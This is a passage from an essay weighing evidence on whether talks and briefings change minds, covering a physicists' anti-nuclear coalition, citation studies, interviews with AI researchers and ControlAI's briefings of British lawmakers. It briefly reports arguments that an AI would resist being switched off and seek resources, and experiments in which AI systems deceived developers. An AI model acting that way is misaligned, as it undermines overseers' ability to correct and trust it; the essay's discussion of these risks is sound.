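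Each visit began with a colloquium on the world's arsenals, the weakening of arms control treaties and some steps that could reduce the danger soon. A smaller meeting followed for anyone who wanted to discuss the subject further or join. In slides for nuclear engineers, the Physicists Coalition for Nuclear Threat Reduction listed education and advocacy as its two goals and added that "the purpose of the first goal is to serve the second goal."

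Speakers have adapted the format. When von Hippel spoke to the physics department at William & Mary in March 2024, students could meet him at noon, four hours before the talk, to hear about working with the coalition (William & Mary, *Danger of nuclear war*, 2024). For a nuclear engineering colloquium at the University of Michigan, Di Fulvio put the recruiting discussion after the talk (*Actionable Ideas for Nuclear Threat Reduction*). Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who had given about a dozen of the talks by early 2023, tells audiences outright that she wants to persuade them to get involved. Such candour seems wise, because physicists would probably notice the purpose anyway and might resent finding it out for themselves.

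The founders reported little or no pushback against their central message that the nuclear status quo is unacceptably dangerous. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because people who find such a talk political or irrelevant can skip it, and audiences tend to be polite to guest speakers.

### How many listeners joined

By the autumn of 2022, the coalition had held more than 100 colloquia for more than 4,000 attendees and had about 850 members, according to APS's *Physicists Coalition for Nuclear Threat Reduction Touts Achievements*. Dividing the round figures gives

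4,000 ÷ 100 = 40 attendees per talk

850 ÷ 4,000 ≈ 0.21 members per attendee

Forty is a respectable audience, since the economics seminars that Dupas and colleagues logged drew 28 people on average. A conversion rate of 21% would be remarkable for an hour's talk, but it is an upper limit, reached only if every member joined as a result of a colloquium. The coalition also recruited through webinars for members of an APS forum on physics and society. Others may have joined because a colleague told them to, and the founders and speakers presumably count as members too. Some of those who signed up at a colloquium would have joined anyway once they heard of the coalition.

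Later figures suggest that the true rate is well below the limit. The coalition moved to the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, in October 2022. CBRNE Central's *Physicists Coalition D.C. Engagement Days* (2024) reports a network of over 1,100 scientists by the spring of 2024. In October 2024, Prager put the number recruited at around 1,500 in Peace Magazine's *Physicists Against the Bomb* (2024). ACDIS's *From the Lab to Capitol Hill* (2026), the announcement of a talk at the University of Illinois, puts it at more than 2,000.

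| Date | Talks or institutions | Members | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2021 | 60 universities | 340 | Physicists Coalition for Nuclear Threat Reduction |
| Autumn 2022 | Over 100 colloquia | About 850 | APS |
| February 2023 | About 130 universities | About 900 | Radio Free |
| April 2024 | Over 140 institutions | Over 1,100 | CBRNE Central |
| October 2024 | Not given | About 1,500 | Peace Magazine |
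| April 2026 | Not given | Over 2,000 | ACDIS |

Membership did not rise in step with the number of talks, as it should have if the talks were producing the members. The first 60 visits came with about six new members each, the next 40 or so talks with about 13 each, and the following 30 with fewer than two. The ten institutions after that came with about 20 each, which would be half of a typical audience. These rounded figures mix talks with institutions and leave out repeat visits, which partly explains the variation. Even so, it's hard to believe that audiences became ten times easier to recruit within a year or so. A good share of the later members must have come by some other route. In January 2023, for example, more than 1,000 scientists signed a coalition statement condemning Russia's nuclear threats, more than the coalition then had as members.

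The early period probably gives the best estimate, since most people then joined through colloquia. Sixty talks to 40 people each would have reached 2,400 people, and 340 members would be 14% of them. The 340 still include people recruited through webinars and people who would have joined anyway. Grego's impression is compatible with a lower figure. After almost every talk, she felt that "at least a few people" might make the issue a priority.

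Joining is also a small commitment. The coalition organises its advocacy centrally to minimise the time members spend on it, though Prager told Peace Magazine that it wants "advocates, not just people on a mailing list". He conceded that many physicists have little time or inclination for politics. In the autumn of 2020, about 250 members contacted congressional offices some 400 times by email, phone and virtual meeting. That is an average of 1.6 contacts each, but a few dozen members could have accounted for most of them.

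A one-year fellowship that pairs young scientists with experienced mentors provides better evidence of lasting commitment. It began with four fellows. In 2022 it more than doubled its intake and received three times as many applications as the year before. More than half the coalition's members were students, postdoctoral researchers or junior faculty. One former fellow, Barbara Cruvinel Santiago, a doctoral candidate at Columbia, said that meeting scientists who worked on policy had made a policy career seem more attainable. Another, the astronomer Roohi Dalal, went on to work on space security. Both were already interested enough in policy to apply, but a year with a mentor may do more than a single colloquium to turn that interest into a job.

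The coalition has since put more effort into taking members to Washington. Its first D.C. Engagement Days, in April 2024, began with a compulsory day of training on a Sunday. Members then spent two days in meetings the coalition had arranged with congressional offices and executive branch officials, according to the Arms Control Association's *Physicists Coalition D.C. Engagement Days*. The visits are now annual, and members use them to discuss nuclear testing, new weapons, missile defence and the circumstances in which the United States says it would use nuclear weapons. A three-day trip takes far more effort than sending a form email, so the number of members who go each year would be a more useful statistic than total membership.

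By June 2026 the Arms Control Association, which had ten staff and a budget of around $1.6 million for all its work, employed a policy and communications manager for the coalition, according to its *2026 Annual Meeting* (2026). The coalition has also begun to look abroad, and in 2023 it held a workshop in Italy with participants from 20 countries. Prager and Dalal see Canada as a promising next step, since discussion of nuclear weapons is heavily restricted in countries such as Russia and China.

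### The letters for New START

The coalition's first campaign got the results it sought, though perhaps not because of the campaign. In late 2020 its members asked Congress to support an extension of New START, the 2010 treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. They also asked Congress to remove $10 million for nuclear test preparations from the Senate's defence bill. The APS counts more than 175 letters to Congress about the treaty. On 3 February 2021, two days before the treaty was due to expire, the two governments extended it for five years. "Both legislative goals were achieved," Mian and colleagues wrote that May.

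The letters may not have helped. Reif and Bugos (2021) report in *U.S., Russia Extend New START for Five Years* that Joe Biden had supported an extension during the presidential campaign and did not need the Senate's approval for it. The lawmakers who received the letters therefore had no vote on it. Russia had long supported an unconditional five-year extension, the longest the treaty allowed. Once Biden won, some extension was very likely even without the physicists.

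The length of the extension was less certain, because some of Biden's advisers reportedly favoured a shorter one. Lawmakers who had heard from physicists may have pressed the White House for the full five years. But other arms control experts had written directly to Biden on 30 November to ask for the same, according to Arms Control Association's *No Deal Yet as New START Expiration Nears*. Two senators had also introduced a bipartisan bill calling for an extension in 2019, before the coalition gave its first talk. Crediting the physicists' letters would require evidence of a lawmaker who acted because of them and an official who took notice. Mian and colleagues name neither, and they describe the campaign as one small part of a larger effort by many organisations.

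The test money is a better case for the coalition because Congress did decide that issue. But the same larger effort was behind the decision, and 400 contacts is a small number for two issues and a whole Congress.

New START could not be extended again and expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered the previous September to keep to its central limits informally for another year. Donald Trump called this a "good idea", but the United States never formally replied, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026). Russia said it would stay within the limits for as long as the United States did. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the American, Russian and Chinese leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) criticises the continued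 lack of negotiations on a successor treaty.

The coalition had about six times as many members when the treaty lapsed as when Biden extended it. A simple explanation for the different outcomes is that different presidents made the decisions. Crediting the physicists with the extension would imply that they became less effective as they grew.

### Whether talks spread research

Researchers have studied ordinary academic talks more rigorously, mostly by counting citations. Papers presented at conferences would get more citations even if the talks did nothing, because organisers accept promising papers and people attend talks that already interest them. An ideal experiment would choose the papers at random, and a hurricane provided something close to that.

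The American Political Science Association was due to hold its annual meeting in New Orleans on 30 August 2012. It cancelled with less than 48 hours' notice because of Hurricane Isaac, after publishing the full programme. de Leon and McQuillin (2018), in *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, compared the stranded papers with those from the three previous years. Citation habits might have changed in 2012 for other reasons, so they also tracked papers from a similar meeting in the Midwest that took place every year. The dataset covered 29,142 papers in all. The method, known as difference-in-differences, amounts to

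effect of cancelling = (2012 papers − earlier papers, at the cancelled meeting) − (2012 papers − earlier papers, at the Midwest meeting)

Cancellation made a paper about three percentage points less likely to be cited within two years, and about five points less likely within four. Holding the meeting raised a paper's chance of being cited by about 40%, which implies that roughly one paper in eight would have been cited within four years without it. The estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, because the authors had already prepared their talks and the association posted the printed programme to everyone. It depends on the two meetings' papers otherwise following the same trend. The authors' publication records and affiliations moved in parallel over the period, which supports that assumption.

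Less established authors gained most clearly, apparently because presenting helped them improve or finish their papers. For better-known authors, presenting seemed to work as advertising, bringing extra citations from people in the same session. In related work, de Leon, McQuillin and colleagues found that the same cancellation made participants 16% less likely to write a paper together later, but did not reduce the number or quality of their later papers.

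Computer scientists benefit from presenting in person even though nearly all their papers are free online. Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues showed this in *Intentional and Serendipitous Diffusion of Ideas*, using data from an app in which people at 25 computer science conferences marked papers they liked and planned their days. People could not see two papers they had marked if both were presented at the same time. These clashes were unrelated to the papers' quality, so they worked much like random assignment. Being free to see a presentation raised a person's chance of citing the paper within two years by 1.5 percentage points, an increase of about half over a low baseline. For unmarked papers in the same session, the chance rose by 0.5 points.

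Both effects were concentrated among papers close to the attendee's own earlier work, so accidental discovery looks most promising for papers on AI risk that relate to what attendees already study. A mainstream machine-learning researcher may well pick up a safety paper about a method they already use, but is less likely to pick up one about the long-term future of humanity.

Older evidence points the same way. Mathematicians who attended the same conference were more likely to cite each other, especially if they had been in the same session. During and after the First World War, Allied countries barred scientists of Germany and its allies from international conferences, and citations between the two camps fell. The war ended many other contacts too, so the boycott can't explain the whole fall. Minondo (2020) summarises both findings in *Comments are welcome*.

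Minondo also tested whether seminars improve papers, by following the projects of 2,067 doctoral candidates who left leading American economics departments between 2000 and 2018. Minondo used the acknowledgements in the published papers to count the seminars, conferences and individual commenters behind each one. Good papers attract invitations, which would make seminars look useful even if they weren't. Minondo therefore controlled for whether the candidate had chosen the paper to show to employers, assuming that people pick their best. Papers with one standard deviation more seminars, or about five on top of the average three, appeared in journals with a 31% higher impact factor. For individual comments, the figure was 16%. Conferences made no detectable difference once the model included seminars and comments.

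The 31% comes from comparing papers by the same author, which leaves only 276 observations. In the full sample of 685 papers, with a control for the quality of the author's institution, the estimate is about 13%. Candidates may also know things about their papers that a simple marker for the best one doesn't capture. The direction of the result is still believable, because a seminar leaves much more time for questions than a conference talk.

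None of these studies measured belief. Researchers may cite a paper out of courtesy, and publishing in a better journal mainly benefits the speaker. For someone studying how an AI system might evade its overseers, a departmental seminar could be the most useful talk to give because the audience will find the mistakes. A coalition speaker gives a colloquium for quite different reasons, so the two kinds of talk are best judged separately.

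### Who gets invited

Departments tend to invite speakers who are already prominent. Minondo's earlier paper, *Who Presents and Where?*, examined research seminars at American economics departments in 2018. Scholars with stronger research records were more likely to be invited, and scholars were more likely to accept an invitation from a top department. Distance made both invitations and acceptances less likely. Well-known researchers can therefore spread new ideas easily among leading departments, while a young researcher at a remote university may have few chances to present. Minondo also found that presenting at a top department helped a paper more than presenting elsewhere, so the advantage of prominent scholars probably compounds.

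The evidence on whether departments favour men when inviting speakers is mixed. Minondo found no sign that economics departments were less likely to invite women. But Christine Nittrouer and colleagues counted 3,652 colloquium speakers at 50 prestigious American universities in 2013–14, across six disciplines from biology to history, and found that men were more likely to speak even after allowing for how many men and women were available at each rank. In the same project's surveys, women did not report turning down invitations more often than men. The two studies cover different disciplines, and economics departments may have been making an effort to invite women by 2018. Dupas and colleagues showed that women invited to speak in economics are interrupted more often than men.

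The Physicists Coalition largely approached departments itself instead of waiting for invitations. It had the name of the APS behind it, a staff member to contact departments and a list of available speakers, and it chose places for political reasons rather than academic rank. A single researcher worried about AI has none of this. Famous scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton can speak wherever they like, but most people who work on AI safety are young, and many work outside universities. They would probably do better to offer a department a technical result in its field than a warning.

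### Ninety-seven conversations about AI

For AI, the most informative early study used private conversations instead of a lecture. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then at Stanford University, interviewed 97 AI researchers by video for roughly 40 minutes to an hour each. Gates found most of them by emailing people with papers at the 2021 editions of NeurIPS or ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences, and a smaller number through recommendations. The sample was much broader than the audience of an AI safety talk would have been, although people with no interest in discussing the future of AI could ignore the email.

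Gates first asked what the researchers expected from AI, and then put two arguments to them. The first was the alignment problem, which is that a highly capable system may pursue something slightly different from what its designers intended, with dangerous results. The second was that a system with almost any goal has an instrumental incentive to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources, because both help it reach the goal. Each researcher could object and Gates could reply, which a colloquium speaker can't do with every member of an audience of 40.

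Maheen Shermohammed and Gates published the numbers in 2023. About three quarters of the researchers thought that humanity would eventually build AI with very general abilities, though many put it more than 50 years away. The researchers were split on both arguments. Those who doubted the first often expected ordinary development and testing to catch the problem, or pointed out that humans aren't perfectly aligned with each other either. Those who doubted the second tended to say that designers would choose safer objectives or that someone would be monitoring the AI. People who expected very capable AI at some point were more likely to accept the arguments, so the disagreement about danger was partly about how capable AI would become.

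Five to six months later, 82 of 86 researchers answered a follow-up. Of these, 51% (about 42 people) said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% (about 12 people) said it had led them to do something new at work. Even if none of the other 15 of the original 97 interviewees had felt a lasting effect, the share who did would still be 43%.

The lack of a comparison group is a more serious problem. Nobody asked similar researchers who hadn't been interviewed whether their beliefs about AI had changed over the same months. Several striking systems came out in the spring and summer of 2022, including the image generator DALL-E 2, and some researchers would have started thinking about advanced AI because of them. The follow-up did include a question about the effect of the interview itself, but people are poor judges of what changed their minds, and these researchers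 had been talking to a pleasant interviewer who plainly cared about the answer. Reporting a "lasting effect" also doesn't mean agreeing, since a researcher who came away with a better argument against the alignment problem could have said yes.

The 15% who reported a new action are harder to attribute to politeness. That figure can't be compared directly with the coalition's upper limit of 21%, because doing something different at work takes longer than adding one's name to a list. The colloquium takes less time per person recruited, since one talk to 40 people might recruit up to eight, whereas Gates needed about seven conversations for each person who reported acting. An organiser who wanted a few researchers to change their work might still prefer the conversations.

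Only 55 of the interviewees discussed whether they might work on alignment themselves, and 13 were potentially interested. Gates tended to skip the question with people who had rejected the arguments, so 13 out of 55 overstates the interest in the whole group. Almost all the interested researchers said they would need more knowledge, a specific research question or some incentive. Some of the others wanted to see examples of the problem in existing systems first. A speaker could supply a research question and some examples in an hour, which may be more useful than another argument that the danger is real.

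A small study that Gates ran with Collin Burns, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, is further evidence for this. They gave introductions to AI safety to 28 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, and asked how much they liked each one, agreed with it and learned from it. The researchers preferred pieces that machine-learning researchers had written for their own field, and liked technical material better than philosophical material. A series by the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt, about how larger systems can acquire unexpected abilities, ranked first. A long report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on AI systems that seek power ranked last, just behind an essay by Ajeya Cotra on why alignment might be hard.

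With only 28 readers, the exact order shouldn't be given much weight. The most popular texts also may not be the most persuasive, because a text that claims less is easier to agree with. Carlsmith argued for a real chance of catastrophe by 2070, and a reader could dislike his report and still remember it longer than Steinhardt's posts.

### What AI researchers know of the arguments

The interviews took place before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so they record what researchers thought before most of the public had used a capable AI system. Interviewees who expected that very general AI would never arrive most often said that progress at the time didn't seem to lead there. Few speakers would hear that objection in the same form today. Of Gates's interviewees, 76% had heard of AI safety in some sense, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment.

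More researchers now accept that there is a problem. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. After reading a description of the alignment problem, 54% of those asked called it very important or among the most important problems in the field. Only about 15% of the people contacted responded, and people with strong views may have been more likely to do so. More important for a speaker who hopes to redirect research, respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on alignment now than on other problems in AI.

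For a 2025 paper, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and asked directly about their familiarity with such ideas. About 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for the second of Gates's arguments. The sample is small, and some of the others may have known the idea under a different name. Even so, most of the audience in a computer science department will not follow a speaker who uses the term without explaining it.

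The least worried experts in Field's survey were also the least familiar with safety concepts, and Field concludes that communication should begin by explaining them. That's sensible advice for a colloquium, where people from outside the speaker's specialty need the explanation anyway. But the explanation may not make them more worried. Researchers who are already concerned have a reason to read the safety literature and learn its vocabulary, so their concern may have come before their familiarity with the concepts.

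## Briefing lawmakers and officials

A briefing reaches people who already hold some authority in government or work for someone who does, whereas scientists who hear a talk can influence a government only through what they do afterwards. Researchers have also tested briefings more rigorously than colloquia, in several trials that randomly selected which lawmakers received one. The results are encouraging for simple local policies, but much less so for advocates who want a lawmaker to take a position.

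### What 45 minutes changed in Brazil

The strongest evidence comes from two experiments in Brazil. For *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) worked with the national confederation of municipalities, which gave them access to thousands of mayors. Brazilian mayors are directly elected and have considerable power over local matters such as preschools and property tax.

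The first experiment tested whether research changes officials' beliefs. It involved 764 officials, most of them mayors, from 579 municipalities. Working privately on a tablet, each official estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. Hjort and colleagues then offered them the result of a real evaluation, picked at random from four, and told them only its location and sample size. To see the result, officials could give up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average they were willing to give up tickets worth about $36.

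After seeing their first result, officials moved on average about 37% of the way from their own estimate towards the study's. They gave more weight to larger studies, though less than the difference in size warranted, and no more weight to studies from Jamaica and Colombia than to American ones. About 28% did not change their estimate, and 15% moved in the wrong direction. Rounding may explain some of these responses, because the tablet accepted answers only in coarse steps. The officials gave their new estimates within minutes, so the experiment can't show whether the change lasted.

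The second experiment measured what mayors did. In late 2016, 1,818 mayors of small and medium-sized municipalities attended a convention in Brasília before starting their terms. Hjort and colleagues randomly chose 881 of them and invited them to a session on raising local tax revenue. A Brazilian instructor spent 30 minutes explaining trials in which reminder letters had led more people to pay their taxes, then took questions for 15 minutes. Mayors left with a short written summary. The other 937 were not invited to the session but could attend the rest of the convention.

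Of the invited mayors, 37.9% attended the session. Interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later and reached at least one official in 81% of them. About 32% of municipalities in the comparison group were using reminders, and attending raised the likelihood of using them by 10.3 percentage points. The range of uncertainty runs from roughly zero to 21 points, so the true effect could be much smaller.

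An organiser controls invitations rather than attendance, so the effect per invitation is more useful for planning:

0.379 × 10.3 ≈ 3.9 percentage points

That is one extra municipality for about every 26 invitations, or for every ten mayors who attended, an impressive effect for a 45-minute session. Tax officials in the mayors' municipalities also had more accurate beliefs about the letters, which suggests that mayors passed the information on.

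Something other than the research may have persuaded the mayors. Some may have just learned that reminder letters existed, or been prompted to think about tax collection. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation without the evidence might have worked as well. But they found no change in the use of financial incentives for taxpayers, which makes a general interest in tax collection a less likely explanation.

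### Why nuclear and AI policy are harder

Hjort and colleagues picked reminder letters to taxpayers partly because they are cheap, easy to send and not obviously controversial. A mayor who likes the idea can order the letters and collect the taxes within the same term.

Changing one person's mind could be enough to change the policy in Brazil, but it usually isn't in a national legislature. A member of Congress who accepts the case against a new nuclear missile can't cancel it alone. The member has one vote among 535, and the missile has a manufacturer, a budget and workers in other members' districts. A British MP who wants to restrict the most powerful AI systems needs the support of ministers or a majority of MPs, and the restriction may achieve little unless other countries adopt something similar.

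The evidence on nuclear and AI catastrophe also differs from what the Brazilian mayors heard, which was that letters had increased tax compliance by about 12% in trials. Nobody can run trials of nuclear wars or of losing control over AI, so researchers who warn of human extinction cannot report a sample size, which officials in the first experiment paid attention to. Experts also disagree widely about how likely either catastrophe is.

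The Brazilian results suggest that busy politicians will spend 45 minutes on research and retain some of what they learn for more than a year. But 3.9 points per invitation is probably an optimistic estimate for briefings on catastrophic risk.

### Trials in American legislatures

American trials come closer to the situation of a lawmaker with one vote among many. In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) arranged for a staff member of a state legislature's veterans' caucus to brief 76 legislators one by one, and all 76 agreed to meet. Each meeting covered four bills, randomly chosen from sixteen. The staff member explained the problem, the current law and the cost, and made clear that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills.

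Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills they were briefed on, compared with 8.1% of the other bills. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Zelizer described this as one extra cosponsor for every 20 legislators briefed on a bill. Since each meeting covered four bills, about five meetings produced one extra cosponsorship. In a later experiment, the effect on a briefed legislator's close colleagues was about 60% as large as the effect on the legislator, so the benefit may extend beyond the people in the meeting.

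Information could also reduce support for a bill. One of the sixteen bills contained a serious drafting error, which its sponsor later fixed. Briefed legislators were about 16 percentage points less likely to cosponsor it and 17 points less likely to vote for it. A single bill is weak evidence, but a researcher who gives honest briefings should expect some listeners to become less supportive.

Who gives the briefing may matter too. A year later, in the same legislature, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, had a caucus staff member brief some legislators and a citizen advocate brief others. The advocate, a disabled veteran who knew many of the legislators, met 22 of the 24 assigned to him. Both gave the same information about the bills.

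Legislators cosponsored 16.3% of bills without a briefing, 13.5% after the advocate's briefing and 26.7% after the staff member's. But by chance, the staff member was assigned more of the bills that were popular anyway. After adjustment for this, the staff member's briefings raised cosponsorship by 4.0 percentage points (standard error 3.1) and the advocate's lowered it by 1.2 points (standard error 2.1). Camp and colleagues suggest that neutral staff are more credible than outside advocates. This is plausible given Zelizer's earlier result, but the difference between the two briefers in this trial could easily be due to chance.

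In their other three experiments, professional lobbyists emailed about 200 legislators in a northern state about education funding. In two of these, the lobbyists asked every legislator to tweet support for the funding, but included a one-page research summary only for randomly selected programmes, to separate the effect of the information from that of the request. The summary made no detectable difference. Legislators tweeted support in at most 3.4% of cases with or without it, so email is a weak way to ask for a public commitment.

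Camp and colleagues also cite a trial in which lobbyists changed legislators' public positions only when they took the legislators' staff to dinner. In another trial, phone calls from an interest group had no effect, though there was some evidence that calls from constituents had one.

### Asking offices what they need

The Research-to-Policy Collaboration, a programme run from Pennsylvania State University, starts with what lawmakers need rather than what researchers want to tell them. Its staff ask a congressional office what it is working on and what evidence would help, then match it with a team of trained researchers. The researchers may write a fact sheet, testify or comment on the wording of a bill, but they do not lobby. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* describes a pilot in which ten congressional offices made 79 requests for evidence.

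In *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues tested the programme on policy for children and families. They randomly assigned 96 congressional offices to the programme or to a comparison group that received publicly available research materials. Over the next six months, about 23% more offices in the programme than in the comparison group introduced a family bill containing research language. The two groups were equally likely to introduce family bills of any kind, and their use of research language had not differed beforehand.

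Staff in the programme also rated research 7% more valuable for understanding issues, but no more valuable for deciding policy directly or for defending a position they already held. This looks like conceptual rather than instrumental or symbolic use of research.

Research language in bills is a modest measure of success. A bill can call for a study, or mention one, and still be bad, and Congress passes only a small fraction of the bills its members introduce. Crowley and colleagues did not show that the programme changed any law. But in one respect family policy is much closer to nuclear or AI policy than tax reminders are, because it also requires members of Congress to persuade each other. *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* (Crowley and Scott, 2023) reports similar results for substance abuse, human trafficking and state legislation.

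The programme also affected the 226 researchers in the trial, whom Crowley and colleagues randomised separately. Those who received only a standard training curriculum became less active in policy over the period and saw less benefit in it for their own research, while those in the programme stayed active and came to value it more. For a university trying to keep scientists engaged with government, this may be as useful as the effect on the bills.

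Email can reach far more offices, with smaller and less certain benefits. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023), in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, emailed researchers' fact sheets to 3,034 state legislators on health committees and compared them with 1,016 legislators who received none. Each recipient got up to 75 emails over about a year. Legislators who were sent the emails posted 24% more social media messages containing research language about COVID-19. However, they wrote fewer posts about creating or sharing new knowledge, and posting about research does not mean using it in legislation.

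In an experiment reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some emails contained expert information, some told a story about AI's effects, and the rest described the think tank. Expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, compared with the description of the think tank. Legislators were as interested in the ethics of AI as in its economics, and this held for both parties, according to LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024). The experiment measured only whether the emails got lawmakers' attention, but it suggests that a briefing on AI can include a concrete case as well as data without losing their interest.

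People interviewed for *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators* said that political calculation often outweighed research, especially on controversial issues. They mentioned how a bill would affect members' districts and who opposed it. Nuclear weapons have long been controversial, and AI is becoming so.

### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI, a non-profit campaign group, briefs lawmakers on the danger that AI could cause human extinction. It wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. At the end of a briefing, its staff ask the lawmaker to support a public statement. ControlAI can therefore count how many of the lawmakers it briefed agreed, a measure most academic briefers lack.

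Leticia García Martínez, who leads the British briefings, describes the method in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025). ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament at first, so its staff emailed members and kept following up. Two staff usually attended each meeting, which lasted about 45 minutes. Between 80% and 85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, and many welcomed a chance to ask basic questions.

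The briefers open by showing the parliamentarian a 2023 statement, and its list of signatories, in which leading AI scientists and company heads called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. García Martínez prefers this to simply asserting that AI could kill everyone, because a policy adviser lacks the standing to make that claim convincingly. The briefers then explain that engineers train AI systems without fully understanding how the systems work, and describe experiments in which systems deceived their developers. They also bring opinion polls and press cuttings. To support the case for regulation, they compare AI with aircraft and medicines, which companies must show to be safe before selling them.

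They then ask the lawmakers to support a three-paragraph statement. It notes the warning about extinction from scientists and company heads, adds that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and calls on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. By mid-May 2025, after more than 70 briefings, about one in three of the lawmakers ControlAI had met had signed it, although parliamentary staff had told the organisation that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

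The request also helps show whether a meeting succeeded. Praise is a poor sign of success because parliamentarians are polite and seldom tell a visitor that a meeting wasted their time, García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Some of them wanted to be asked for something. One interrupted an explanation to say, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" García Martínez now mentions possible next steps earlier in the meeting.

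By 5 May 2026 the statement had 125 signatories, 93 from the two houses at Westminster and 32 from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, and reported that about 48.5% of the politicians who had not already supported the campaign signed after a meeting. Effective Altruism Forum user lgonza and a co-author give these figures in a comparison of ControlAI with other campaigns.

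It would be wrong to divide 125 by 160 and conclude that nearly four in five meetings succeeded. The 48.5% leaves out people who signed without a meeting or before one began. Applied to 160 meetings, it gives

0.485 × 160 ≈ 78 signatures

so around 47 of the 125, more than a third, probably came by some other route. lgonza attributes only five to ten signatures to emails from constituents. Colleagues who had already signed may account for many of the rest.

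Better briefing is only one possible explanation for the rise from one in three to nearly one in two. García Martínez says that growth became easier after 40 to 50 signatures, when supporters began to introduce colleagues and signing looked less risky. People introduced by a friend are probably more sympathetic already, and AI was in the news much more by 2026. One in three is therefore a better estimate than the later rate of what a new group would achieve with strangers. Even that may be too high for a legislature as a whole, because members with no interest in AI could ignore the emails.

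### The comparison with eight campaigns

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight earlier British campaigns and judged its recruitment "at or near the top". They have an obvious conflict of interest, which they disclose. Both belong to the Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI supplied some of the data and commented on a draft. The two authors also chose the comparison campaigns and rated how demanding each one's request was, and they end by recommending more funding for ControlAI.

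Several of the eight are hard to compare with ControlAI. Greenpeace collected pledges from voters, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign collected them from local councillors. Results UK, an anti-poverty charity, counted members of parliamentary groups over 40 years. Three campaigns that asked MPs to back a particular position are fairer comparisons. The table uses lgonza's figures but counts only MPs, since the campaigns differ in whether they approached peers or members of other legislatures.

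| Campaign | Aim | MPs | Months | MPs per month | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Binding rules for the most powerful AI | About 46 | 16 | 2.9 | About 3 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature law | 192 | About 66 | 2.9 | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on the European Union | 87 | 12 | 7.3 | 3–5 |
| The Big Ask | A law to cut carbon emissions | 412 | 42 | 9.8 | 10–20 |

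On this count, ControlAI recruited MPs at the same pace as Zero Hour and more slowly than the other two. Its lead over Zero Hour in the original comparison comes from peers and members of the devolved legislatures, and the latter have no vote at Westminster. The 16 months also start in December 2024, but García Martínez dates the first briefings to September 2024.

ControlAI had a harder start. Few MPs had thought about superintelligence when it first wrote to them, whereas climate change was a familiar issue with many supporters. The People's Pledge had a wealthy chairman, a sympathetic press and Boris Johnson's signature within ten days. The Big Ask, run by Friends of the Earth, had far more staff and got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs, who then had only to add their names to a parliamentary motion. ControlAI's small team did well to recruit at Zero Hour's pace on a new and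 alarming subject, but the numbers don't show that it was exceptionally fast.

Signing up backbenchers is also different from reaching ministers. lgonza reviewed official disclosures from late 2024 to the end of 2025 and found at least 530 meetings between ministers and AI companies or their allies on AI-related business, compared with about one for ControlAI. At the department responsible for AI policy, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind alone had 37 meetings there, while all non-industry voices combined had 28.

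lgonza concedes that these figures are not directly comparable. ControlAI concentrated on ordinary MPs, whose meetings nobody has to disclose, and it also briefed the prime minister's office. Ministers have good reasons to meet companies, and many of the meetings may have been about investment or public services rather than safety rules. Still, a minister who hears from companies several times a week can probably discount a statement signed by 46 of the 650 MPs.

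### What the signatures show

ControlAI can take credit for most of the signatures, because without its campaign there would have been nothing to sign. This is better evidence of influence than the Physicists Coalition has from its letters on New START, which supported an outcome Joe Biden already wanted. But signing a public statement doesn't show that a briefing changed a lawmaker's mind. Some signatories may have been worried about AI already, and ControlAI hasn't published a survey of what lawmakers believed before and after a briefing.

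The wording also leaves room for disagreement. Signatories accept the documented fact that experts have warned of extinction, but they need not share those experts' estimate of the danger. Members of the governing party could sign partly because the statement asks ministers to keep an existing promise. Signing did not mean endorsing a ban on superintelligence. García Martínez reports that some supporters have since called for one, which is better evidence of conviction than signing the original statement.

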